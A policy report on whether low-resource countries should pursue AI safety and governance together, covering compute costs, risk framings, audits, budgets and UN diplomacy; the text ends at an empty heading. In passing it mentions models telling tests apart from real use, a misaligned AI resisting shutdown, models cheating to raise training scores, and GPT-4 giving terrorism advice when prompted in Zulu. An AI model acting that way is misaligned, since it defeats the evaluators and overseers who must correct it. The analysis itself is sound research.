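# AI Safety and AI Governance in Low-Resource Countries Without Frontier AI Developers: Whether to Pursue Them Together

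## The question and the terms it depends on

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Only a few companies, nearly all in the United States or China, build the most capable AI models, but people almost everywhere use those models or are affected by how others use them. The government of Nigeria or Laos can buy, restrict or study such a model, but it has no authority over the company that trains it.

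Low-resource countries without frontier AI developers have other urgent needs to fund, so it is an open question whether they should work on AI safety at all. One answer is that they should, by combining the engineering that makes AI systems behave as intended with the laws and institutions that direct how people build and use them. The case for this relies on inexpensive steps, such as introductory courses, small research projects, public campaigns and policy advice.

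### Frontier developers and the open-weight gap

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Where to draw the line is a matter of convention. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold in California's Senate Bill 53, which counts a general model as "frontier" if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. On outside estimates, neither Mistral AI in France nor Cohere in Canada had crossed that threshold by the end of July 2026, though both train and release their own general models. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, the computing power behind frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, so a company could cross 10^26 next year and still be further behind the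 leaders than it is today.

The same two countries also lead in the number of models. *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly survey, lists 59 notable models from the United States in 2025 and 35 from China.

The most obvious obstacle for everyone else is money. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the most expensive training run as of July 2026 at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the 2023 level. That covers only the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with about a tenth going to the final runs behind the models it released and the rest to experiments, synthetic data and other research. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all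 of 2023.

Most of that money buys chips, or time on them. AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, and demand still exceeds supply, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026). Customs records give an idea of where the chips go. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves less than a fifth for every other country, rich or poor. Five American companies owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

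Electricity accounts for only 2 to 6% of development costs, according to Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, but getting enough of it to one place is difficult. The largest data centres now draw nearly a gigawatt, roughly as much as a million American homes, and a site of that size costs about $38 billion before it opens.

Developing frontier AI also takes skilled people, but they are not enough without money and chips. The United States has the most AI researchers and developers, but Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) ranks Switzerland and Singapore first per head, and neither hosts a frontier developer. Poor countries have much further to go in building a skilled workforce. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites estimates that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read a simple text by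 the age of ten, and that 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. Those who do become AI specialists can earn far more abroad, and many leave.

A country that cannot train a frontier model may still be able to get one nearly as good. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that training sets) anyone can download, study and, with enough computing power, run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag of the best open models as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first matched their scores on a composite index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows daily until someone releases a better open model; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out on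 4 November. Raschka adds that the leading companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months in an estimate from May 2026, and six to seven months for cyber skills in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks on the forum LessWrong, finds that open models trail by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. We would expect this difference if developers tune open models to tests they can see, though the private tests may just cover harder skills. Three months looks like the low end, and a researcher who plans to study dangerous abilities on open models should probably assume a gap of more than half a year.

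Large models are expensive to run, even though downloading them costs little. Moonshot's Kimi blog lists K3.1 Pro in the "3T" class, which means it has roughly three trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model takes up three terabytes. An Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a laboratory would need nearly forty of them just to load the model. Compression might halve that number, and a university could rent the chips by the hour. Smaller models need less hardware, and in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less.

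### Technical safety and governance

Technical AI safety is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to measure whether they do. It includes evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. For example, a researcher in Ibadan might write three hundred requests for help committing bank fraud, give them to a chatbot in English and in Yoruba, and count how often it complies in each language.

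AI governance means the laws, standards, institutions and agreements that direct how people build and use AI, and the work of designing them. A typical task is drafting a rule on incident reports, which requires deciding which harms trigger a report, who must send it, to which office and how fast, and what happens to a company that fails to report. Much of this drafting now concerns general-purpose AI (GPAI), a legal category in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 for models that can perform many different tasks and fit into many products.

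Some tasks involve both AI safety and AI governance. For example, a health ministry might want a chatbot for its rural nurses and decide to test the candidates before buying one. Somebody has to write clinical questions in the nurses' languages, decide which answers count as dangerous, and repeat the questions often enough to distinguish a model's consistent errors from chance ones. This is engineering work, and it is getting harder. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that models more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed. Test scores have no effect by themselves, so somebody must also write the pass mark into the tender, give an official the power to reject a supplier, and require a new test whenever the developer updates the model.

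The two halves meet in the wording of the rule. When Schwab and colleagues catalogued evaluation duties, they counted a provision only if it told an identified actor to measure or check something and also named the thing. A duty to audit every year, with no word on what the audit examines, did not qualify. A lawyer can hardly fill that hole without knowing what a test is able to measure. Some governments keep a standing body for the purpose, an AI safety institute, which tests advanced models and advises on their risks. (Britain calls its own a security institute.)

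### Three labels, six countries

Writers on this subject use several labels for countries outside the frontier, and the labels do not pick out the same places.

In this report, a low-resource country is a low- or middle-income country that has no frontier developer and little public money, computing power or specialist staff for AI work. The term "Global Majority" concerns history and standing. Okolo and Raji apply it to countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation and whose communities have been racialised as minorities. Under the definition Schwab and colleagues adopt, an AI middle power hosts no frontier developer but has a market, regional influence or regulatory activity that gives it some leverage over how companies deploy their models.

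| Country | Low-resource country | Global Majority | AI middle power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laos | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| Brazil | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| India | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | No | Doubtful | Yes |
| Canada | No | No | Yes, near the upper edge |

Nigeria fits all three labels. An older usage reserved "middle power" for the most advanced economies outside the United States and China, which would have excluded Nigeria. Schwab and colleagues widened the term partly because Nigeria and Kenya are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample. Laos, at the other end, is harder to classify. It has a small market and is not among the twenty jurisdictions Schwab and colleagues mapped. It is also missing from the list of countries that nominated experts to advise Bengio and colleagues, which includes the other five. Poverty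 alone does not explain its absence, since Rwanda is on the list. Whatever influence Laos has probably comes through ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, which has a regional AI framework.

Brazil and India are poor by some measures and strong by others. Okolo and Raji describe India as building significant AI capabilities, and they cite a ranking that places Bangalore and São Paulo among the world's emerging AI hubs. The ranking also includes Lagos, so having a hub city does not show that a country is well-resourced. Singapore is a former colony in Asia but is now very rich, so whether it belongs to the Global Majority depends on how much weight one gives to the past. Okolo and Raji's wording also seems to include China in the Global Majority, so the term cannot serve as shorthand for countries without frontier developers.

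The labels matter because much of the research on governing AI from outside the frontier concerns rich countries, and only some of it applies to poor ones. The basic legal position is the same, since neither Canada nor Nigeria can license or tax an American developer at the point of training. Poor countries can also copy published test methods and the text of a good reporting rule at little cost, and an open-weight model is the same file in every country.

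Findings that depend on a country's market size or regulatory staff apply poorly in low-resource countries. The best known is the Brussels effect, the tendency of companies to follow a large market's rules everywhere because separate versions cost more. It requires a market too valuable for companies to leave. A copied law also needs inspectors, and Okolo and Raji report that critics of European-style rules in developing countries doubt the capacity to enforce them. Test results also transfer poorly, because a model that behaves well in English may behave differently in Lao. So do observations of how people use AI, because adoption varies widely. Bengio and colleagues put it above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

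Advice about supply chains needs the same caution. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides AI production into 137 elements and records which countries hold a position in each. Swiss companies hold nine positions, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese companies hold one position, while Vietnam's territory hosts four. Neither a company's nationality nor an activity's location proves that the government controls anything. The report's country profiles include Brazil, Canada, India and Singapore but not Nigeria or Laos, and advice to bargain with a supply-chain position doesn't help a government that lacks one.

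### Four meanings of "jointly"

"Together" can mean that the same people do both kinds of work. For example, one person might run the fraud test in Yoruba on Monday and draft the procurement rule on Thursday. This may be the only possible arrangement where specialists are scarce, but people who do both will know each less deeply.

It can also mean the same organisation, such as an institute whose engineering and policy teams share a director and a budget, though nobody does both jobs. Or it can mean the same curriculum, in which students learn some of each before most of them specialise. This sense applies to the early pipeline, meaning the courses, student groups, camps and first fellowships at the start of a career in AI safety. The early pipeline is part of field-building, the work of developing the people, organisations and funding that a new area needs. Finally, it can mean the same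 national plan, in which a government funds both kinds of work and gives them common goals, though the engineers and the lawyers may never meet.

Each arrangement can exist without the others, and evidence for one is weak evidence for another. If a course that mixes the two subjects produces good graduates, that doesn't show that a ministry should merge its testing laboratory with its legal office. Even the claim that the course works depends on its counterfactual impact, meaning the difference between what its students do and what they would have done without it. Instead of a joint approach, a country could do only one kind of work, or do one after the other, for instance by training engineers for five years before it sets up a regulator.

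### The argument in numbered form

1. Low-resource countries without frontier developers have a stake in AI safety.
2. They have routes of influence over it: diplomacy, domestic rules, training, research and public advocacy.
3. These routes strengthen one another enough that combining them beats specialising.
4. Therefore these countries should pursue technical safety and governance jointly.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept, but it is also easy to give it too much weight. A country can have a stake in a problem and still do better to spend its money on primary schools, so the premise has to mean that the stake is large enough, and the country's effort useful enough, to compete with other uses of the same money. Premise 2 is also a matter of degree. It depends on whether a government's participation changes anything, since any government can send a delegate to a summit.

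The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Suppose a country has a budget *B*, and that spending *s* on technical safety and *g* on governance lowers its risk by *V*(*s*, *g*). The premise then requires some split, with *s* and *g* both above zero and adding up to *B*, for which *V*(*s*, *g*) is greater than both *V*(*B*, 0) and *V*(0, *B*). The health ministry's test is a case that favours a split, because a score and authority each achieve little without the other. Fixed costs favour funding only one. If a competent testing team and a competent legal team would each take 60% of the budget, an even split pays for two teams that cannot do their jobs.

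There are also two gaps between premise 3 and the conclusion. First, the routes might strengthen one another only within governance, as when a public campaign helps a law through parliament, and that would give no reason to add technical work. Second, even if splitting the money between technical and governance work succeeds, that shows only that a country should do both, which two separate bodies could manage. If "jointly" means with the same people, organisation or curriculum, a defender of the argument must also show that combining the work achieves more than spending the same sums on each separately. A joint national plan is easier to justify because it needs only common goals and some division of the money.

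Premises 1 and 2 could be true even if premise 3 is false. A country like Laos would then still have reason to act, but it might do best to put all its resources into one route, perhaps a few well-briefed negotiators inside ASEAN, and rely on Singapore for test results.

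## Which AI risks give these countries a reason to act

People who think low-resource countries have a stake in AI safety disagree about which risks create that stake. Some worry about what the most advanced models may soon be able to do, while others worry about the ordinary algorithms already used to score borrowers, patients and children.

### Six reasons to worry about advanced AI

Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) make the broadest case in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*. They define highly capable AI as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, and in December 2024 they expected such systems within five to ten years. They argue, for six reasons, that these systems would do the most damage in countries with weak institutions, frequent wars and exports that depend on cheap labour.

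The economic reason is that AI could reduce demand for cheap labour. Many poor countries have grown by selling it, in factories and more recently in call centres and IT services. If software can answer the calls, a company in Ohio has less reason to send them to Manila. Robots could later move factory work back to rich countries too, and most of the profits would go to the countries that own the models. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) describes the same worry, that most of the jobs left could be in farming or low-skilled services. These are forecasts, and even if they come true they are a weak reason for safety work, because a model that behaves as its developer intended can still put a call centre out of business. Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, also expects exporting to get harder, and he concludes that poor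 countries should do everything they can to help their firms acquire AI-enhanced machines.

Armed conflict gives these countries a better reason to act. Africa had around 31 conflicts involving a government in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Autonomous weapons make war politically easier, since fewer of the attacker's soldiers die, and they let a small group attack on a large scale. Abungu and colleagues argue that even rebels who cannot afford these weapons now could get them, because foreign powers supply weapons to the sides they favour (Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates are all accused of doing so in Sudan) and because prices will fall, as they did for drones.

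They argue that authoritarian governments could use AI agents to watch dissidents around the clock at little cost, and that a machine will not refuse to fire on a crowd. About 25 of 45 African countries had lived under one-party or military rule by 1980, and many states in the Global South still have no data protection law or do not enforce the one they have. This risk gives citizens a reason to act, but a government that wants to spy on its opponents has a reason not to, because it benefits from the technology.

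Abungu and colleagues also expect more manipulation, because surveys find that people in Brazil, India and South Africa trust AI more than people in rich countries do, and because schooling is shorter. They cite the website of a safari company's foundation, which puts adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa at 66% in 2020, against 89% worldwide. The link between shorter schooling and manipulation is partly guesswork, because the evidence concerns belief in misinformation, and a persuasive chatbot that knows its user might fool graduates just as easily.

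The cultural reason is that models learn mostly from text that over-represents the West, and developers then tune them with human ratings or written principles that reflect the norms of the people who produced them. One study that Abungu and colleagues cite found that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave far more secular answers than its predecessor GPT-3, and attributed the change to this tuning. Further training on local text would help, but they doubt that it can change what a model treats as right or wrong.

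The last reason is the risk of mass death from a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such a system might resist shutdown and gather resources until people could no longer stop it. This would be as bad for Laos as for California. Everyone has a stake in preventing it, but that does not explain why a poor country should pay for work that a rich one could do.

Abungu and colleagues doubt that domestic rules can do much about these risks. People can get round a ban on an online model with a virtual private network. At the end of 2024, Abungu and colleagues knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society. They want governments to appoint expert study groups and form coalitions that press the leading companies while models are still being developed.

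### Amplification and suddenness

A list of everything that might go wrong does not help a small team decide what to test. Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, try to narrow it to severe risks. They count a harm as critical if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs a country 5% of its yearly GDP. (Hundreds of casualties within a few weeks also qualify.)

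The economic threshold is 5% of GDP, or roughly $40 million for São Tomé and Príncipe, whose GDP is about $822 million. Anthropic and OpenAI set theirs at hundreds of billions of dollars. A loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's GDP but 150% of Kenya's, so a disaster could ruin Kenya while causing losses far below either company's threshold.

Ireri and colleagues then explain how harm comes about by separating the hazard, or source of danger, from the weaknesses that let it cause harm and the number of people exposed to it. They give the example of the malaria eradication campaign that began in 1955, which used much the same methods everywhere. It worked in many regions but failed in Africa, where the hazard was the same but health systems were weaker and far more people were exposed. They expect AI tests to have a similar problem. A model that is safe in a well-staffed hospital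 may be dangerous in a region where only 40% of health facilities have reliable electricity. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

Two further criteria decide whether a critical harm counts as a severe AI risk. *Amplification* means that the harm would not have crossed the threshold without frontier AI. *Suddenness* means that the harm breaks with what came before and arrives too fast for people and institutions to cope in the usual ways.

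The following hypothetical case, built on an outline in the paper, meets both criteria. A group wants to release a toxic agent in a city but has no chemist. A model refuses its questions in English but answers them in a language that the developer barely tested. Within weeks, thousands of people need hospital care in a region with 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per thousand people (the World Health Organization's threshold for universal coverage is 4.45). The case meets the amplification criterion because the group would have failed without the model, and the suddenness criterion because the attack unfolds quickly.

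Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives bad dosing advice in the same language, and a hundred patients a year die of it for ten years. Ireri and colleagues give 1,000 deaths over a decade, without specifying a cause, as an example of a harm that is too slow to be a severe AI risk. They would class these deaths as a societal impact of AI and study them by other methods, even if the deaths passed the but-for test.

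AI-written incitement to ethnic violence, another of their candidates, is harder to classify. To show how large a sudden atrocity can be, they cite a massacre carried out without AI in the Nigerian town of Baga, where Boko Haram fighters reportedly killed between 150 and 2,000 people in five days. For a case to pass the but-for test, an investigator would have to show that the massacre would have stayed small if people rather than AI had written the propaganda, which will rarely be possible.

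The criteria are a sensible way to ration testing, but they do not rank harms by severity, since a thousand deaths are equally bad whether they happen quickly or slowly. The framework also leaves out entirely new kinds of danger, which is a stated limitation. It includes no probabilities, so a finance minister could not use it to weigh spending on AI testing against spending on mosquito nets.

Ireri and colleagues also ask whether Africa might produce its own kinds of misalignment, and they think it probably would not. Training adjusts a model's parameters to raise some score, and a model that can raise the score by cheating will do so anywhere. Model architectures are also the same everywhere. African data differ from Western data, but Ireri and colleagues treat both as samples of one human distribution. When a model fails on unfamiliar data, the new setting has exposed a fault that was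 already there. They therefore expect Africa to reveal universal failures more often than it creates new ones.

This conclusion depends on classifying misalignment by mechanism, which leaves hardly any region able to have its own kind. The claim about exposure has some direct support. Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025) report in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* that OpenAI's GPT-4, now an old model, gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. Anyone with translation software, including people in Europe, could have exploited that weakness. Testing in Zulu therefore protects far more people than Zulu speakers, which is a good reason for South Africans to do the testing and for others to pay for it.

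### Harms from systems already in use

Some African critics think the safety agenda misses harms like the slow deaths from the clinic chatbot. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) separates model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution puts a system to use. Orembo works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee for Kenya's AI policy. Her examples include welfare systems that allow no appeal and credit scores that shut informal workers out of loans. She also cites a UN scientific panel that found machine translations rendering "antibiotics" as "insecticides", an error a model could make even if it had passed every frontier safety test.

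Orembo calls the frontier risks legitimate, but she objects that safety institutes test for little else and that few countries in the Global South take part. She shows that deployment causes many kinds of harm, though she does not say how many people are affected.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, found fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed AI systems in ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone. The real gap between the number of systems and the number of audits is probably wider, since nobody has a comparable list for the other regions.

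Their most detailed evidence comes from an audit of a national system in South America's Southern Cone that scores 3.9 million children so that local offices know which families to check on. The system actually predicts whether a child will enter a programme that separates children from their families. The developers chose this outcome because it was the easiest to predict, although many abused children never enter such a programme.

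The system's headline score was 0.94, on a scale where 1 means that a model ranks every child correctly and 0.5 means that it does no better than chance. But the authorities separate only about 3 children in 1,000, and it is easy to rank the other 997 below them. The system raises an alert for the 5% of children with the highest scores, and this detected 73% of the cases. Out of 100,000 children, it would flag 5,000, catch about 219 of the 300 who were later separated, and miss the other 81. A caseworker who took 0.94 to mean "94% accurate" would trust the absence of an alert too much. The system also scored 16- and 17-year-olds, though its developers had left them out of the training data.

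This evidence calls for caution because Eticas, the organisation behind the paper, sells audits and carried out many of those it counts. The Southern Cone is also one of the richer parts of Latin America. And the child-welfare system is a statistical risk model with no frontier AI in it, so it is not evidence of what advanced models will do. But a government can reduce the risk from such a system by itself, since any ministry can correct or switch off a system that it runs. Having the authority is not enough, though. The auditors delivered their report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it.

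### Whether the two views compete

The budgets suggest that frontier testing and audits of welfare algorithms are not competing for the same money. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put the average AI safety institute's budget at $10 million, or about $110 million for the eleven members of the international network. Most of that is money that rich governments spend on their own priorities, and it would not go to auditors in Bogotá if the institutes closed. Funding for AI in development projects is separate and amounts to $350–600 million a year. Galdon Clavell and Magaard know of no major funder that makes independent evaluation a condition of its grants. The audits are losing out to the deployment of more AI. Less than half of one percent of Brazil's roughly $4.25 billion AI plan is for oversight.

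Competition for staff is more serious. An auditor of a welfare system needs government records and the ministry's permission, while a tester of chatbots needs the model and a good translator. But both kinds of work need people who can design a measurement and interpret the result, and a small country may have only a handful. If the best of them spends a year on biological weapons risks, the credit-scoring system will probably go unexamined.

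The people involved disagree much less than the labels imply. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Abungu, Wiaterek and a researcher from Orembo's institution, covers both immediate and remote risks. Like Orembo, Segun and colleagues want an African safety institute. They also found that only 26.8% of the African states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, so the rest have no safety programme to disagree about.

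The definition of "safety" matters because the word will end up in the mandate of any new institute. If an African institute copied the existing mandates, its staff would test for cyberattacks and loss of control but would have no duty to examine a welfare algorithm. If it defined safety by the suddenness criterion, the clinic chatbot would also fall outside its work. Ireri and colleagues offer that criterion only to identify one class of risk, and it should be used only for that. A sensible mandate would cover both kinds of harm and leave the division of staff time to a yearly plan.

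### The objection from poverty

Most low-resource countries have more pressing problems than either kind of AI risk. According to DT Next's *Two speed AI*, wages and debt service take up to 80% of public spending in many developing economies. Any money for AI safety has to come out of the remainder, which also pays for school buildings, vaccines and roads.

The Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (November 2026) argues that governments with high public debt have little room for costly AI industrial policies and often measure the full cost of such policies poorly. They can still adopt AI by improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses use it well. According to Bove's *Before AI gains materialize* (2026), the rating agency Moody's warns that governments face heavy spending and debt risk before any rise in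 productivity. The *World Development Report 2026* gives an example of how far governments will go to attract investors, a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud and data-centre companies, and warns of a race to the bottom.

These are arguments against subsidies and data centres. They would also count against an expensive safety project, such as a national computing cluster for alignment research, but they barely apply to a small testing team. They favour the governance half of the joint approach, since better governance is among the things poor countries can afford.

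The burden of funding a safety institute depends heavily on the size of a country's economy. An institute with the average budget of $10 million a year would cost Kenya less than 0.01% of its GDP, but it would cost São Tomé and Príncipe an unreasonable 1.2%. If Africa's 54 countries split the cost equally, each would pay about $185,000 a year. This saving is the best argument for the regional bodies proposed by Orembo and by Wiaterek and colleagues in their paper on regional capacity.

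Foreign donors could pay instead, and British and Canadian public money supported one author's work on the paper by Ireri and colleagues. But a grant for AI testing may leave less aid for other uses, such as clinics.

Safety work takes few staff away from health or schooling, because nurses and primary teachers do not become model evaluators. It does take engineers who could otherwise be building a hospital's records system or a bank's fraud detector. The main staffing drawback of safety work is therefore slower adoption of AI, which matters if Proenca is right that poor countries need AI-enhanced machines to catch up.

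### Is the trade-off false?

Wiaterek and Perlo (2025), in *AI Safety and Security Enable Innovation in Global Majority Countries*, call the choice between safety and development a "false dichotomy". They argue that people use AI only if they trust it, that trust requires safeguards suited to local conditions, and that a country with trained staff and sound laws is better prepared to build an AI industry. A longer Brookings Institution commentary, *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries* (Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan, 2025), contains the case studies.

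One of the cases is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost over $2 billion and never produced any power for sale. Wiaterek and colleagues present it as an example of what happens when a country imports a technology and ignores local risks, such as limited engineering capacity. Those risks contributed to the failure, but the government shelved the plant in 1986 after the fall of President Marcos and the Chernobyl disaster, amid allegations of corruption in the contract. The case supports checking for local hazards before an expensive purchase, but it does not show that safety work helps innovation, because concern about safety helped to stop the technology altogether. Someone who believes there is a trade-off between safety and innovation could cite the plant just as well. The comparison with AI is also limited because a chatbot subscription is much easier to cancel than a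 reactor.

Their example of trust is M-PESA, the Kenyan mobile money service, whose security and institutional backing reassured its users. That is plausible for a service that holds people's savings. But they also say that public trust in AI is already high across the Global Majority, and if so, a lack of trust cannot be holding adoption back. Abungu and colleagues treat the same high trust as a danger because it makes people easier to manipulate. On that view, good safety work might sometimes rightly make people trust AI less.

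The strongest of the cases is the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which hit more than 20 government agencies and cost about 2.4% of the country's annual GDP. Preventing even part of that loss would have justified substantial spending, but the country needed ordinary computer security, such as backups and prompt updates. The attack did not depend on frontier AI and was less than half the size that Ireri and colleagues require for a severe risk. AI may make such attacks more common, which strengthens the case for backups more than for AI safety research.

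Wiaterek and colleagues also write that cybercrime cost African nations 10% of GDP in 2021, "or $4.12 billion". The two figures cannot both be right, since $4.12 billion is about 3% of Kenya's GDP alone.

The economics paper *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026) gives better evidence that governance can attract investment. It models trade in AI computing among 85 countries to examine whether poor countries with cheap electricity could export computing. Because everyone pays world prices for chips, production costs differ by only 12–20% between countries, and buyers' doubts about a country's rules or reliability can cancel the advantage of cheap electricity. Lokshin concludes that the binding constraint is institutional credibility, which includes enforceable data governance and stable regulation. But the result comes from a model of one industry, and credibility in it also includes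 access to finance, dependable power contracts and good relations with the buyer's government. None of these involves AI safety work such as testing AI models or preventing misalignment.

So the trade-off is real for only some spending. Clear data rules and security for government computers may pay for themselves. Research on misalignment will not bring a low-resource country more investment or faster adoption, and anyone who wants such a country to fund it should admit that the money has other uses.

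Checks on the systems a government buys are easier to justify, because their cost can be included in the purchase. The Center for Global Development's *Helping LMICs Buy, Build, and Stimulate Quality AI Products and Services* puts public procurement in low- and middle-income countries at 13% of GDP on average, though AI is still a small share of it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard want the deployment budget to fund evaluation in proportion to each system's power over people. A ministry that buys no AI would then spend nothing on testing it, while one that puts a chatbot into a thousand clinics would pay to test whether it confuses antibiotics with insecticides.

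## Whether they can influence how frontier AI is developed abroad

By the time a ministry tests a chatbot it might buy, the developer has already chosen the training data and decided what the model should refuse. A low-resource country can try to influence those decisions by voting with other countries in international bodies, endorsing a treaty before the great powers do, or setting rules that foreign developers must meet to sell there.

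### Votes at the United Nations

In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu's vote counts as much as China's. Researchers on Good Ancestors' AI Governance Summer Fellowship, an Australian programme that ran in 2024–25, proposed that Pacific island countries form a voting bloc there to shape global rules on AI safety, building on their record in climate diplomacy.

Pacific countries would have little influence through their votes alone. Of the fourteen that Okolo and Raji count in the Global Majority, twelve are UN members, so the bloc would hold 12 of the General Assembly's 193 votes. On climate change, the islands made up for this by drafting texts and recruiting allies. Vanuatu led a resolution asking the International Court of Justice what duties states have over climate change. The resolution gained more than a hundred co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote in 2023. The Court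 gave its opinion in July 2025. The islands might seek a similar opinion on whether a state must stop companies on its territory from releasing an AI model that causes serious harm abroad.

But the Court's advisory opinions are not binding, and an Assembly resolution on AI would not be either. The Security Council can issue binding decisions, but the United States and China can each veto them. The islands also had an unusual moral claim on climate because rising seas threaten their land first, whereas a misaligned AI system would be no worse for Tuvalu than for France. And they have little groundwork to build on, since Okolo and Raji found no standalone AI governance framework in any of the fourteen countries in 2025, though Fiji planned to have one by 2027.

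A bloc that included Africa's 54 UN members would be harder to ignore. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches that might show whether one could form. In September 2026, the prime minister of Barbados said that every state should help shape the rules, and South Africa's foreign minister wanted the same for Africa. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI. But Nigeria's vice-president said, "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia", and Argentina's president promised not to regulate AI pre-emptively and to limit the liability of companies that use AI agents. India's foreign minister defended each nation's right to develop its own models. These governments agree that they should have a say, but they would use it to pursue different policies.

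Pakistan's position shows what a majority might accept. At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, its foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, said Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". A slowdown has to limit who may train or use the strongest models, and whoever sets the limits can favour their own companies and allies.

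Dar had a recent example to worry about. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to cut off all foreign access to its models Mythos and Fable (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The government also held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before lifting the restrictions on both companies. A proposal for restraint that doesn't address access would probably lose many of the votes it needs.

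Campaigners from poorer countries had also put access and fairness first when the UN held its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. In a joint statement, the Global Digital Justice Forum and Global South Alliance asked for five things:

- an end to "AI extractivism", meaning the use of poor countries' labour, minerals, land and water for other people's AI;
- "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle from climate law that all countries share a duty but rich ones owe more;
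- action against corporate impunity;
- fairer rules on data;
- investment in public computing power.

None of the five is about how a developer tests a model for dangerous abilities. They can still be reasonable, but a safety coalition would have to bargain for support from groups like these.

The closest thing to a safety coalition so far came from two rich countries. On 21 September, Finland and Norway launched a call for testing before deployment, independent evaluation, common standards and perhaps an international institution. The Norwegian government says 22 leaders supported it at launch.

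On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May 2027, well before that deadline. A government that wants specific wording in the framework would do well to propose it by then.

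### Absence from the Council of Europe treaty

In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on AI. Eleven non-members helped to negotiate it. Five were Latin American (Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay), but none came from Africa, according to Schwab and colleagues, and none came from South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland. Cameroon and Ghana joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, too late to influence the text, which was already final.

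Countries outside Europe may sign the convention, including those that had no part in writing its terms. Yet by July 2025 no Global Majority country had signed, not even the five that took part in the talks. Taking part evidently does not guarantee that a government will want the result. African participation would also have done little to constrain frontier developers, because the convention lets each party decide how to deal with private companies.

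Smaller technical bodies may offer more influence per official. Kenya belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which government institutes from countries such as Britain, Japan and the United States develop ways to test models. A Kenyan engineer who persuades the network to include Swahili in a joint test changes what the institutes measure, without needing a UN vote. This kind of diplomacy also depends on technical skill, because a delegate who has never run an evaluation will struggle to improve one.

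### Endorsing a treaty before the great powers

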